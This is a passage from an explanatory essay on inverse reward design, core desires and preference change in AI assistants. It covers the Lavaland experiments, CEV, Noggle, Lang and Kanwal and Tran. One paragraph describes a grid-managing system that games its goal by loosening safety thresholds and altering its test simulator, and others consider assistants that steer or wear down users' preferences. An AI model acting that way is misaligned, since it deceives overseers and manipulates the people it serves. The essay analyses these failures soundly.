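The true reward is what Alice wants, and the proxy reward is the rule she wrote. She probably adjusted the rule until the robot behaved well on her test maps, so it is a good guide to what she wants on maps like those, but not necessarily elsewhere. IRD therefore assumes that the better a proxy works by the standard of the true reward, in the situation it was written for, the more likely a designer is to write it.

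To state this exactly, we can describe a route by its features, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and a reward by the weight it gives each feature. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 1, each square of dirt 0.1 and each square of grass −0.2. A route that reaches the target over eight squares of dirt and two of grass then scores 1 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. Let w* stand for the weights of the true reward, w̃ for those of the proxy, and M̃ for the situation Alice had in mind. The probability that she writes w̃ is

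P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃)

φ̃ stands for the average features of the routes a robot would take in M̃ if it followed the proxy, so w*·φ̃ is how well those routes score by the true reward. As in the formula for inferring preferences from choices, β measures reliability, here how reliably the designer finds a rule that works.

The robot has the proxy and needs the true reward, so it uses Bayes' rule to reverse the formula:

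P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β · w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is the prior, the probability of each possible true reward before Alice wrote anything. The left side is the posterior, the probability after taking her rule into account. Z(w*) is the sum of exp(β · w*·φ̃) over all the proxies she could have written, with φ̃ recomputed for each. Without Z(w*), the robot would favour any true reward that gives high scores to every route, even though Alice's rule would be no evidence for such a reward.

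No route on Alice's maps crosses lava, so changing the weight of lava changes neither the exponential nor Z. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for lava's weight is the same as its prior. The robot learns about grass from Alice's rule but nothing about lava, which seems right, since she never thought about lava.

Z is very hard to calculate, because the robot would have to plan its routes under every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses only a sample of proxies. The other treats the routes that Alice's rule produces on her maps as if she had demonstrated them, and infers her goal from these imaginary demonstrations. A larger β means more of these demonstrations.

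### Planning for the worst reading

The robot still has to decide what to do when it is unsure about lava. Maximising the expected reward would amount to following the average of all the possible rewards, which ignores how much they disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of possible true rewards from the posterior and had the robot choose the route whose worst score was highest:

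chosen route = argmax over ξ of [ min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ) ]

where ξ is a route and φ(ξ) its features. If even one sampled reward treats lava as a disaster, the robot goes round it.

This rule needs a point of comparison, for a reason Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose the robot has two options, and the features happen to be measured so that the second scores zero under every reading. The robot will then choose the second unless the first is better under every reading. The zero point is usually arbitrary, so designers have to choose one deliberately. They can set the score of the starting position to zero, which makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very unsure. They can also set the score to zero for the average features of the routes it would have taken on the original maps, so that it falls back on its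 old behaviour. The baseline from the original maps worked best in the 2017 tests, probably because the new maps were much like the old ones.

### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers counted how often the robot entered a lava square.

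In the two simpler versions, the robot could recognise each kind of terrain. One version only added lava. In the other, two sensors had always agreed during training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A robot that took Alice's rule literally might head for the lava. A robot using IRD can't determine which sensor the rule was about, so it goes to the square that both identify as the target. IRD reliably avoided lava in both versions.

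The harder versions had no label for lava. The robot saw each square as a list of 50 numbers, and the proxy came only from examples of dirt, grass and target. When the researchers fitted the proxy directly to 1,000 such examples, the results were much like those of the simple versions. When they first used a classifier to sort each square into one of the three known types, both robots did worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The IRD robot had to reason about routes over terrain that the classifier had already sorted, which made it harder to find a reward that matched those routes and to estimate how uncertain that reward was.

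The experiment showed that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but it did not test those assumptions on people. The researchers chose the proxies themselves, at random in the simpler versions. Like the formula for choices, the model treats people's errors as random. "Inverse Reward Design" also notes that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

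### Nadia's Sundays

When Nadia's brother lived with her, she told her assistant, "Keep my Sundays free." She may have wanted to rest, or she may have wanted time with him. Suppose each meaning has a prior probability of 0.5. An empty Sunday served both equally well, so she was equally likely to give this instruction whichever she meant. If we call that likelihood L, the posterior probability that she meant rest is

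(0.5 × L) / (0.5 × L + 0.5 × L) = 0.5

Years of obeying the instruction would not have changed this figure, because both meanings recommended the same thing every week.

Her brother is now in a distant hospital, so the right plan depends on which of the two things she meant. If she wanted rest, the assistant should leave the day empty, but if she wanted time with him, it should book a long train journey. The following scores are invented, on the assumption that being asked a question is a slight nuisance.

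| | She meant rest | She meant time with him |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Sunday empty | 10 | −10 |
| Book the journey | −10 | 10 |
| Ask her first | 9 | 9 |

Either guess has an expected score of zero and a worst score of −10, whereas asking always scores 9. If one meaning has probability p, acting on it without asking has an expected score of 20p − 10, which exceeds 9 only if p is above 0.95. If the assistant can't reach Nadia, it could buy a refundable ticket.

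The assistant's behaviour could depend on the point of comparison if it couldn't ask. If it fell back on what it used to do, it would leave the day empty. That seemingly cautious choice would keep Nadia and her brother apart every Sunday, even if she had wanted time with him.

In the 2017 model, a proxy also counts as evidence only through the behaviour it would have produced in the original situation. "Keep my Sundays free" and "keep my Sundays for my brother" would therefore count as the same evidence if both had led to the same empty Sundays, but a human assistant who heard the second would know what to do now.

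### Asking earlier and asking better

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, gets more information from the designer by asking questions. In its example, Alice adjusts a flight-booking program until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one. The system then asks her to choose between two rules, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight available, but her choice of the second shows how much she dislikes flying overnight. In simulations, as few as five small questions led to better decisions in new situations than ordinary IRD.

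These questions still can't reveal how much weight the designer gives to something missing from the original situation, such as lava. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) addresses this by having the robot propose new situations in which the designer's rule might fail and ask the designer what she would want in them. While Nadia's brother still lived at home, her assistant could have asked what she would want on Sundays if he moved away.

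Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) used IRD to make goals easier to state. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, people write a separate rule for each situation, and the system looks for one true reward that would explain them all. In studies with 30 people using grid maps and 60 using a simulated robot arm, this method took 51.4% less time on average than writing one rule for every situation, and it reduced regret, the reward lost by not acting in the best way, by 69.8%. But the researchers showed participants the target behaviour, so the studies measured how well people could express a known goal and didn't test whether they knew what they wanted.

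More recent work deals with proxies in other ways. *RDA* (2026) addresses the forward problem of finding a reward function that makes a system carry out an instruction. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to weaken learning where the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a reason to keep asking. It proves that, under certain conditions, making a fixed goal safe for a sufficiently capable system would take a prohibitive amount of information. In one example, a system managing an electricity grid has the goal of reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator that is supposed to test its work. The main theorem makes the unrealistic assumption that knowing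 the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, but the paper argues that relaxing this assumption would not remove the problem. It suggests that a system should keep updating its goal as it observes and questions the designer. For Nadia's assistant, this would mean returning to the question about Sundays whenever her circumstances changed.

### What IRD shares with core weighting

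With both IRD and core weighting, the system infers the purpose behind a surface wish and then works out what would serve that purpose now. In Noggle's network, a core desire combines with beliefs about how to satisfy it to produce a peripheral desire, while in IRD a true reward combines with a situation to produce a proxy.

IRD can even correct for some false beliefs. M̃ is the situation the designer expects the system to face, and she may be wrong about it. When Nadia asks for help applying for the night job, she believes it pays more. An assistant that set M̃ to match this belief could infer that she probably wants money, and then see that the night job would not bring her more of it. The assistant would need to know what she believes about the pay, but core weighting requires that too.

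The purpose IRD infers need not be a core desire. If a diner asks for ketchup, the true reward may be a meal with ketchup on it. IRD infers what the speaker was trying to achieve, whether she was acting on a whim, doing a friend a favour or pursuing a lifelong project. It doesn't test whether the aim is good for her, or whether she would still have it if she were better informed about everything else. This makes IRD less ambitious than core weighting, but also less likely to attribute a deep purpose to a small request.

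### When a person has more than one aim

A true reward can include many things, with a weight for each, so IRD can handle someone who values both rest and her brother's company. But it assumes that the person has a single set of weights, which she already knows implicitly and tries to express. Nadia's attitude to cigarettes doesn't fit this assumption. After a hard shift she might say, "Buy me a pack on the way home," and on a calm morning, "Don't let me buy cigarettes." Each instruction expresses what she wanted when she gave it, and neither is necessarily a badly worded version of the other.

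Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) study a similar conflict in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*. Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. A system that learns from her words might assign a high probability to her preferring toast, while one that learns from her choices assigns a high probability to cake. The usual way to combine two pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods. But when each source nearly rules out what the other supports, every possible reward gets a tiny probability, and scaling these up to add to one is likely to give a meaningless answer.

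Their alternative keeps the system uncertain about the true reward. It simulates behaviour that sometimes follows one reward and sometimes the other, infers a single reward that would explain the mixture, and repeats this with different proportions. In a simulated kitchen, the system should ideally make dough, which both cake and toast require, and then stop, because the next step would rule one of them out. The method was better than most of the alternatives at keeping either reward from dominating, although the system sometimes did nothing. They also proved that following any of the inferred rewards is never worse, by the true reward, than following the worse of the two original ones. This guarantee would not help Nadia much if the worse reward represented her craving.

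Keeping options open and asking questions makes sense if the system is missing a fact. But the assistant may already know that Nadia craves cigarettes and wishes she didn't. If it asks what she really wants, her answer may depend on whether it asks after a shift or in the morning. It needs a rule for deciding which of her answers has authority, and IRD does not supply one. CEV would use her wishes about her wishes, while core weighting would use what else in her life depends on each desire.

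### A prior that favours core desires

A designer could try to add such a rule by giving a higher prior probability to true rewards that serve a person's core desires. Suppose Nadia's morning instruction is 20 times as likely if her true reward counts against smoking, and her evening instruction is 20 times as likely if it counts in favour. The two instructions cancel out as evidence, so the posterior equals the prior. If the prior gave a probability of 0.9 to the reward that protects her health and her ability to look after her brother, the assistant would follow her morning instruction.

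This settles the conflict, but the evidence contributes nothing to the result, which the designers decided in advance. The posterior of 0.9 looks like a discovery about Nadia, but it is their assumption. They would do better to state that assumption openly and defend it with arguments like Noggle's.

A mistaken prior could leave Nadia worse off in the Sundays example. Suppose the designers reason that her brother is central to her life, and give a probability of 0.97 to the meaning "time with him". This is above the 0.95 threshold, so the assistant books the journey without asking. If Nadia meant rest, she gets an outcome worth −10 instead of the 9 she would have got if the assistant had asked.

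The stronger the prior, the longer the mistake lasts. Suppose Nadia sometimes says she is exhausted, and that she is twice as likely to say this if she had meant rest than if she had meant time with her brother. One such remark lowers the odds in favour of time with her brother from about 32 to 1 to about 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, and the assistant starts asking again. With a prior of 0.999, it would take six independent remarks, and with a prior of 1, no number would be enough.

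Planning for the worst possible meaning would limit the damage, but it would also make a prior that favours core desires nearly useless. If the assistant drew 100 possible meanings from a distribution that gave rest a probability of 0.03, rest would have about a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The assistant would then take rest as seriously as the other meaning. But the same prior can keep a less cautious assistant from asking the questions that would reveal a mistake.

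A more basic objection is that a prior in IRD should reflect how likely a person is to have meant something, whereas centrality concerns how much it matters to her. These can differ greatly because people often ask for small things. Nadia's brother matters far more to her than ketchup, but when she asks for ketchup she is almost certainly not talking about him. An assistant that confused importance with likelihood would keep interpreting her requests as being about her brother, and might do so even when she wanted a Sunday to herself.

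Core weighting therefore fits better in the reward's weights than in the prior over what a particular request meant. The assistant would use ordinary evidence to work out what Nadia meant by "free", and separately give her brother's welfare a large weight when comparing plans. If it learned that she had meant rest, it could leave the day empty as she asked and mention that there is a Sunday train to the hospital. It would still need a way to find out what is central to her, because IRD takes the prior and the possible rewards as given.

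The list of possible meanings can also be wrong. Hadfield-Menell showed in his thesis that if a robot's model of someone's preferences omits something she cares about, the robot can keep making mistakes indefinitely, however much it observes. Nadia may have wanted her Sundays free to practise singing while her brother was out, and she would probably not have said so. An assistant would miss this if it asked her to choose between rest and her brother, but it might find out by asking what she used to like about those Sundays.

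## Whether core desires should themselves be open to correction and change

An assistant that knew Nadia's central concerns would still have to decide whether to treat them as beyond correction. A central concern can rest on a false belief or aim at something cruel. It can also conflict with other central concerns, or become less central as the person changes.

### False beliefs at the core

A hypothetical man, Tomas, has spent twenty years promoting an ineffective herbal remedy because he believes it cures sick children. His job, his savings and most of his friendships depend on it. CEV would correct his belief, because CEV is based on what he would want if he knew more. Noggle's rule leaves the core alone, and Noggle includes convictions in the core as well as desires, so an advisor that followed this rule strictly might help Tomas sell more of the remedy.

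Noggle can answer this case because he describes a core desire as one that a person takes as an ultimate end, and Tomas wants to promote the remedy only for the children's sake. An advisor can therefore leave Tomas's concern for children unchanged and correct his belief about the remedy, however much of his life depends on it.

This doesn't work for Alfred, who loves his robot puppy for its own sake and would lose that core desire if he learned it was a robot. It still seems right to tell him. Noggle protected core desires so that a person's good would depend on what she cares about, and Alfred cares about an animal that does not exist. A defender of core weighting should therefore also correct core desires that rest on factual mistakes, and protect them only from changes that would require a different character or outlook.

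Many central convictions are not simply about facts. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose rules for how AI systems may influence what people want, and one of these rules concerns beliefs that shape preferences. If b is such a belief, the system must not be expected to make it less accurate:

expected error of b at time t + 1 ≤ error of b at time t

The system may also reduce the error where reliable evidence exists. Kanwal and Tran apply the rule only to factual errors and advise caution where the evidence is limited. Under this rule, an advisor could show Tomas the results of clinical trials but could not treat someone's religious or political ideals as errors just because it disagreed with them.

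### Cruel ideals

Noggle compares a complacent bigot in a racist society with a reformer whose life is full of conflict. The bigot may well have the higher well-being. Noggle uses "well-being" almost as a technical term for how a life goes from the point of view of the person living it, and he leaves open whether a person's good also has an objective side. For him, the bigot's higher well-being doesn't settle which life to lead, and the reformer's life may be morally better or more admirable.

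CEV seems better able to correct the bigot, since prejudice usually involves false beliefs about other people, and he may also wish to be kinder. But some cruel people might have neither false beliefs nor a wish to change. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. More knowledge and faster thinking would make him better at causing suffering without changing his desire to cause it.

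Petersen hopes that a highly intelligent machine would look for coherence among everyone's goals, and estimates a 30% chance that such machines would automatically be ethical. Everyone's goals taken together would certainly count against Caligula's, but a procedure that used them would no longer be a way of working out what Caligula wants.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, discusses a similar problem for AI advisors that help people live by their own values. Suppose a user sincerely believes in eugenics, including forced sterilisation. One remedy would be to block values that fall well outside accepted opinion, but in a racist society this would not block racist values. Lang thinks the advisor's close questioning of the user is more promising, since bad values may not survive much self-examination. This might work on someone who already has doubts about their values,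 but Gibbard's Caligula has no such doubts.

Designers would do better to separate what serves a person from what the assistant is willing to do for that person. The assistant can refuse to help Caligula hurt people without pretending that he doesn't want to hurt them deep down. Yudkowsky took the same position on Fred's wish to kill Steve.

### A divided core

In Rosati's example, Randy is a follower of Ayn Rand who has memorised her book *The Virtue of Selfishness*. He is puzzled that even his family find him rude and dogmatic, and he seems to grow lonelier the more faithfully he lives by his principles.

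We usually judge what would make a person better off by her core values. But if friendship is also one of Randy's core values, he has to ask whether to change part of that standard. On Noggle's account, he can judge this by the part he isn't questioning. Noggle compares this to Neurath's ship, which its crew have to rebuild while sailing it.

Suppose Randy also cares about honesty, his work and his parents. Rand's principles may have helped him at work, while his dogmatism hurts his parents. He might then keep his ambition but give up his contempt for people who need help, which would let him have friends without abandoning all of Rand's principles.

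This method favours whichever commitment has had the most time to shape the others. If Randy has chosen his job, his politics and his habits to fit Rand's philosophy, most of his core will support it, and the method will probably decide against his wish for friends. The rest of his core is then a poor basis for choosing between the two, because Rand's philosophy shaped much of it.

Noggle also says that questions about well-being gradually turn into questions about what kind of person to be as a proposed change comes closer to the core and affects more of it. An advisor can therefore say with some confidence that Randy would be better off if he were less rude, but it would have much less basis for saying that he would be better off as a monk.

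### How anyone could revise a final value

What Petersen calls Hume's dilemma is an argument that nobody can learn a new final value, meaning something wanted for its own sake. Petersen presents it as a problem for AI systems, but it applies equally to Randy. Learning requires a standard of success. If Randy gives up selfishness because it fails by some further standard, then that standard was his final value all along, and selfishness was only a means to it. If selfishness doesn't fail by any standard, the change is arbitrary, like one caused by a blow to the head, and we wouldn't call it learning.

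Petersen answers that final values are often vague, and that people can learn by making them more specific. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge stops hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. We could say that he acquired a new final value, or that he had always wanted happiness and learned what it consists of. Petersen sees no sharp line between the two descriptions.

On this account, one way of specifying a vague value is better than another if it fits better with everything else the person believes and wants. Petersen compares the task to a seating plan for a wedding. The planner scores how well each pair of guests gets on, then looks for the arrangement with the highest total. Likewise, any belief or desire may have to be revised if that makes the whole set fit together better.

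The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. The philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested that he apply his own theories, and Raiffa is said to have replied, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." Petersen illustrates the choice with invented scores. The last two columns below show the weighted totals, with weights listed in the order research, comfort, culture.

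| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Harvard wins with the first set of weights and Columbia with the second, so the result depends on how the Raiffas choose the weights. They scored and weighed ten objectives, committed to the result in every way except formally, and waited a week to see how they slept. Petersen thinks people worry over such choices because they believe that some balances really are better than others. If so, they are trying to specify a further value, such as happiness.

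This explains how Randy could revise a core value for a reason, but not which value he should revise, because he could also become coherent by ceasing to want friends. Petersen uses "thinkful wishing" to mean adjusting what we want to match what we can get, as when someone decides that the grapes out of reach were probably sour. An AI that aimed only at coherence might notice that Nadia's brother is in a distant hospital and help her care less about seeing him. It therefore needs a rule against weakening a core desire just because it is hard to satisfy.

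### A core that changes

An advisor sometimes has to respond to a user whose values are already changing. Lang calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. The advisor can "drop anchor" and keep to the values the user began with, or "chase the horizon" and adjust to whatever she now aspires to.

Lang imagines an advisor that uses interviews, and perhaps records of the user's behaviour, to build one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be. The advisor then gives the advice that seems most likely to bring her closer to being that person. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered her. The advisor reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian, and she replies that this isn't her ideal at all.

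Lang lists three possible explanations for why a person might deny holding an ideal that the advisor attributes to her. The advisor's models may have been wrong from the start, the person may really have changed, or she may still hold the ideal but deny it because it is hard to live up to. "I never believed that" suggests the first explanation and "I no longer believe that" suggests the second, but someone making excuses could say either.

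An advisor that never revised core desires would hold people to convictions they had outgrown, but one that always deferred to new desires would help the vegetarian abandon her ideal whenever she was tempted. Lang proposes that the advisor and user reason together instead. The advisor asks the vegetarian what she used to believe, how she felt when it gave its advice, and why the ideal now seems wrong. It might also ask whether she has met equally demanding standards before.

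A large, sudden change in values with little apparent reason needs more explanation than a small one with an obvious motive. The user has to show only that her values have changed, not that the new ones are better. Until then, the advisor should normally support the outlook she has endorsed after deliberation. If the evidence remains unclear, it should leave its models unchanged and wait.

### Telling a lapse from a real change

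Lang suggests that feeling one has betrayed oneself is evidence of a lapse, while feeling estranged from the old ideal is evidence of a real change. Suppose Nadia says after a hard winter that she no longer wants her life to revolve around her brother, and that she feels guilty about it. The guilt might mean she is exhausted and still cares as much as ever, but people who really do leave a demanding way of life often feel guilty too.

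To see how little the guilt might show, suppose that 80% of people in a lapse feel guilty and that 60% of people who have really changed do as well. These figures are invented. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a lapse after learning of Nadia's guilt is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57

This is little better than chance. Lang acknowledges that such signs can mislead, as when Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery but is right to do it. Lang argues for a design but reports no trial with users, so the proposal doesn't show how often the method would succeed.

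The method also favours people who argue well. Randy could defend either side of his conflict for hours, whereas Nadia might only be able to say that something feels different. Lang allows that a person may be unable to find an answer by introspection, and that people with little self-insight may need a different design.

A trial period would probably tell Nadia's assistant more than a long conversation. She could arrange a paid carer two evenings a week and see how she feels after a month. If she was only exhausted, rest should restore some of her wish to look after her brother, but a real change should persist. The Raiffas' week of waiting served a similar purpose. Leaving the models unchanged in the meantime also has an effect, because the assistant would continue to plan her weeks around her brother. While the assistant is unsure, it should prefer steps that make sense on either explanation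 and that she can easily undo.

### Judging from the later self's standpoint

An advisor's questions can also influence the answer. Lang warns that people tend to defer too much to machines, even about their own values. If the assistant tells Nadia that she is only tired, she may believe it and go back to her old life, which would seem to confirm the diagnosis.

Kanwal and Tran put this kind of influence at the centre of their account. In their model, x is the state of the world, θ is what the person wants and b is what she believes. The AI takes an action a, and m is the way its designers have arranged the interaction, including how it presents options. All of these affect what happens next:

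(x, θ, b) at time t + 1 depends on (x, θ, b, a, m) at time t

The system therefore can't treat the person's preferences as a fixed target, because it helps to change them. One of Kanwal and Tran's conditions for acceptable influence is reflective endorsement. Let τ be the whole course of events up to a final time T, and let θ_T be what the person wants at that time. The condition is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

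where D measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. This makes sense of many ordinary cases. A child who resents practising the piano may later be glad that she kept it up.

But a system could also meet the condition by shaping the person who judges it. If an assistant gradually made Nadia indifferent to her brother, the later Nadia might look back with complete satisfaction. Kanwal and Tran therefore limit the system's influence. They compare what a person would want under the system with what she would want under a baseline such as minimal intervention, and cap both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

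Suppose that we could measure Nadia's concern for her brother from 0 to 1, and that it would stay at 0.9 under the baseline. With the assistant, it falls by 0.01 a month. After ten months, the gap from the baseline is 0.1, and the monthly gaps add up to 0.55. If the limit on the sum were 0.5, the assistant would break it in the tenth month, although no single month's change was noticeable. Kanwal and Tran describe the other limit as restricting how fast preferences change, but their formula restricts only the size of the gap. With that limit set at 0.1, a sudden drop of 0.09 would be allowed.

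Both limits depend on the baseline. If the baseline were an existing app that would have changed Nadia just as much, the gap would be zero. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline and the thresholds for others to choose. They also concede that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when a person's life would otherwise involve addiction or violence. Helping Nadia stop craving cigarettes could exceed the same limits as making her indifferent to her brother.

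Requiring approval from every version of the person would be stricter. Kanwal and Tran discuss a proposal by Carroll and colleagues to accept a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Inaction always passes this test, so a system using it would probably do very little.

A less demanding rule would require Nadia's permission before a change and her approval after it. She has long wanted to be rid of her craving, so she could authorise help with that, but she has never asked to care less about her brother. The rule would allow the first change and forbid the second, even if she would be equally content after either. Her permission would count only if the system had not manipulated her into giving it.

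### Whether an idealised self could decide

Permission given in advance is less useful when someone wants to know what kind of person to become. Suppose Nadia is seriously considering becoming a singer and leaving her brother's care to others. She could ask what an idealised version of herself would choose, but there is a sceptical argument that no idealised self can settle the question.

Different ways of idealising Nadia might produce different versions of her, if only because each version learned the same facts in a different order. To decide which version to trust, she needs a reason to prefer one method of idealisation. The facts alone may not give her one, since every version could know all of them. Her present opinions about how to reflect might, but they may conflict or be mistaken. She could ask which method her idealised self would choose, but she would first have to know which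 idealised self to ask.

An idealised self's approval of the method that produced it does little to justify that method. A cult member may be grateful for the process that converted him, but his gratitude gives no one else a reason to go through it. According to the sceptical argument, an idealised self therefore has only as much authority as a person decides to give it. In choosing between the two lives, Nadia would partly be making herself into someone rather than discovering who she already was.

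The argument is strongest where the idealised selves disagree. If nearly every well-informed version of Nadia would be glad to stop smoking, it hardly matters which one she consults. The argument also doesn't show that her choice would be arbitrary, since she can still justify it by what she cares about now. But it does count against treating her core desires as binding. Her brother's central place in her life gives an assistant a reason to protect her concern for him from outside influence, but not to stop her from reconsidering it. Yudkowsky made similar room for choice in CEV, where he wanted the AI to keep the options open and wait when humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made.

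### Who has the last word

Yudkowsky proposed that when human helpers disagree with a friend, they should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He argued that people are bad at predicting what others would want and too ready to interfere in others' lives for their own good. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he adds that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and tried to act on his behalf.

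Yudkowsky allowed exceptions to the rule, such as parents and children, and did not extend it to very powerful machines. Suppose someone gives Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous but grants it anyway when Fred orders it to stop arguing. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing Fred by giving him this genie and killing him with a bullet.

An ordinary assistant is closer to the friend than to the genie. Its model of Nadia may be wrong, and she can recover from most of the decisions it helps her make. If she has heard its reasons and still wants to sing, it should help her find a teacher. It may still think she is mistaken, and may say so again if something important changes.

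The assistant can decline to help when the harm would be grave and permanent. Declining still leaves the decision to her, unlike secretly steering her. Illness complicates this rule because it may cause the disagreement. Kanwal and Tran note that bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from those that result from coercion or pathology. An assistant could refuse to plan a starvation diet for the woman with anorexia and urge her to see a doctor. Only people who can examine her and be held accountable should decide whether to treat her against her will.

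In practice, the companies that build assistants decide how much a user's disagreement counts. *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its AI model Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. A company could likewise promise users the final decision and still produce an assistant that wears down their objections. Nadia would be better protected if she could also see and change what her assistant had recorded as central to her.

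## Whether centrality can be defined

Before an assistant can show Nadia a record of what is central to her, its designers must decide what "central" means. Research on value alignment gives them little help. Smart and colleagues found that 90% of the papers they read treat values as measurable, although most never define them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) generated shallow preferences using instructions that specify only that each should not be a deep value.

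A core desire, as Noggle describes it, supports many others, is an ultimate end and matters a great deal to the person. These features usually go together, but a definition has to determine whether a desire with only some of them is core. The table gives invented figures for Nadia on four possible measures.

| What Nadia wants | Felt strength (out of 10) | Other wants that would lapse without it | Endorsed on reflection | Years held |
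|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother's welfare | 6 | 4 | yes | 15 |
| Honesty | 3 | 0 | yes | 20 |
| Money | 5 | 3 | yes | 10 |
| Cigarettes | 9 | 1 | no | 12 |
| Singing on stage | 4 | 2 | no | 18 |
| The night job | 7 | 0 | yes | under 1 |

Suppose Nadia's employer has overpaid her by mistake. Under plan A she reports the error and spends her free day with her brother. Under plan B she keeps quiet and spends the money on cigarettes and singing lessons. If the assistant adds up the felt strength of the wants each plan serves, plan B wins by 13 to 9. Plan A wins by 4 to 3 on lapsing wants and by 35 to 30 on years. It also wins by 9 to 0 on felt strength if the assistant counts only the wants Nadia endorses. The advice therefore depends on the measure, and plan A's lead on lapsing wants would become a tie if one more want depended on singing.

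### Felt strength

We can define felt strength as how strongly a person feels drawn to something when she thinks about it, averaged over a month. Felt strength is different from centrality. For example, Nadia feels more drawn to the night job than to anything except cigarettes, but she will stop wanting it as soon as she learns what it pays.

The average is also less definite than it looks. In *Valence & Normativity*, the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) uses "valence" for the positive or negative value that the brain gives to a thought. In the introduction to the series, he places it closer to wanting than to liking. The valence of a plan depends on how the person describes it to herself. Going to the gym may appeal to someone when she thinks of keeping a New Year's resolution and repel her when she thinks of the noise and the cold. Nadia's 9 for cigarettes may likewise come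 from moments when she imagines the taste. If she more often imagined how she looks to herself while smoking, the figure would fall, although the place she gives smoking in her life would not change.

### Wants that would lapse

The second measure is closest to Noggle's picture of a network. For a desire d, let

L(d) = the number of Nadia's other wants that she would lose if she lost d and kept the same beliefs

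Nadia's brother comes first on this measure, as he should, but money comes second. Suppose the four wants that depend on her brother are the want for money and the three wants that depend on it, including the night job. Money then gets its whole score from her concern for her brother, which it serves. Noggle can exclude money because it is not an ultimate end for her.

Honesty has the opposite problem. It scores zero because it limits Nadia's other wants and does not produce them. If she stopped caring about honesty, she would lose none of the wants in the table, but she might gain some, such as a wish to keep the overpayment or to exaggerate her experience on an application. Designers could count the wants that would appear as well as those that would disappear, but they would need another measure to distinguish Nadia's honesty from something like a fear of heights. Someone who lost that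 fear might want mountain holidays, a top-floor flat and a job on a building site, but the loss need not change who she is.

A further difficulty affects people whose concerns support one another. Suppose Nadia wants to stay in nursing both because she needs the pay for her brother and because she likes helping patients. If she lost either concern, the other would keep her in nursing, so her wish to stay adds nothing to either concern's score. Someone whose concerns all supported one another in this way could score zero on every concern and appear to have no core.

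Counting links avoids this, because a want can have links to several others at once. *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept* (Chen, Urminsky and Bartels, 2016) tested whether people judge identity by such links. The study gave 239 people a list of 16 features, including honesty, hobbies, childhood memories and height. Participants marked which features caused which others, and rated how much a change in each would disrupt a person's identity. The more links a feature had, the more disruptive they tended to think a change in it would be. Among people answering about themselves, the average individual correlation was 0.34, but it fell to 0.15 for only the 12 features the researchers had chosen as important. Links therefore separate important features from trivial ones better than they rank the important ones, and an assistant choosing between honesty and singing needs a ranking.

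Another of their experiments compared two versions of the measure. One counts all of a feature's links, whether it is the cause or the effect. The other, causal depth, counts only what a feature produces, directly or through other features. It starts by giving every feature the same score and then repeats the calculation

new score of i = Σ over j of (how much j depends on i) × (old score of j)

until the ranking settles. The versions disagree about a man called Jack, whose shyness, awkward manner and liking for solitary activities all help to cause his memories of a lonely childhood. The memories have three links, but they produce nothing. Shyness has one link, but it is a cause. Participants had to say who was more likely to be Jack, a man without the memories or a man without the shyness. Across vignettes with this structure, they chose the man without the effect only 39% of the time,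 so most of their choices treated the well-connected effect as more important than any one of its causes. When a single feature caused the other three, they chose the person missing an effect 70% of the time. Both results fit the counting of links, but causal depth explains only the second.

L(d) resembles causal depth, since it counts only what depends on a desire. Ordinary judgements about identity also seem to give weight to what leads up to a concern. That would make honesty more central for Nadia if her upbringing, her friendships and her years on the wards all contributed to it. In *We Do What We Are*, Chen, Urminsky and Yu link the same count, over seven studies, to how important people find an identity and to what they buy. But these studies measure what people believe about causes, and a person can be wrong about how her own concerns are causally connected.

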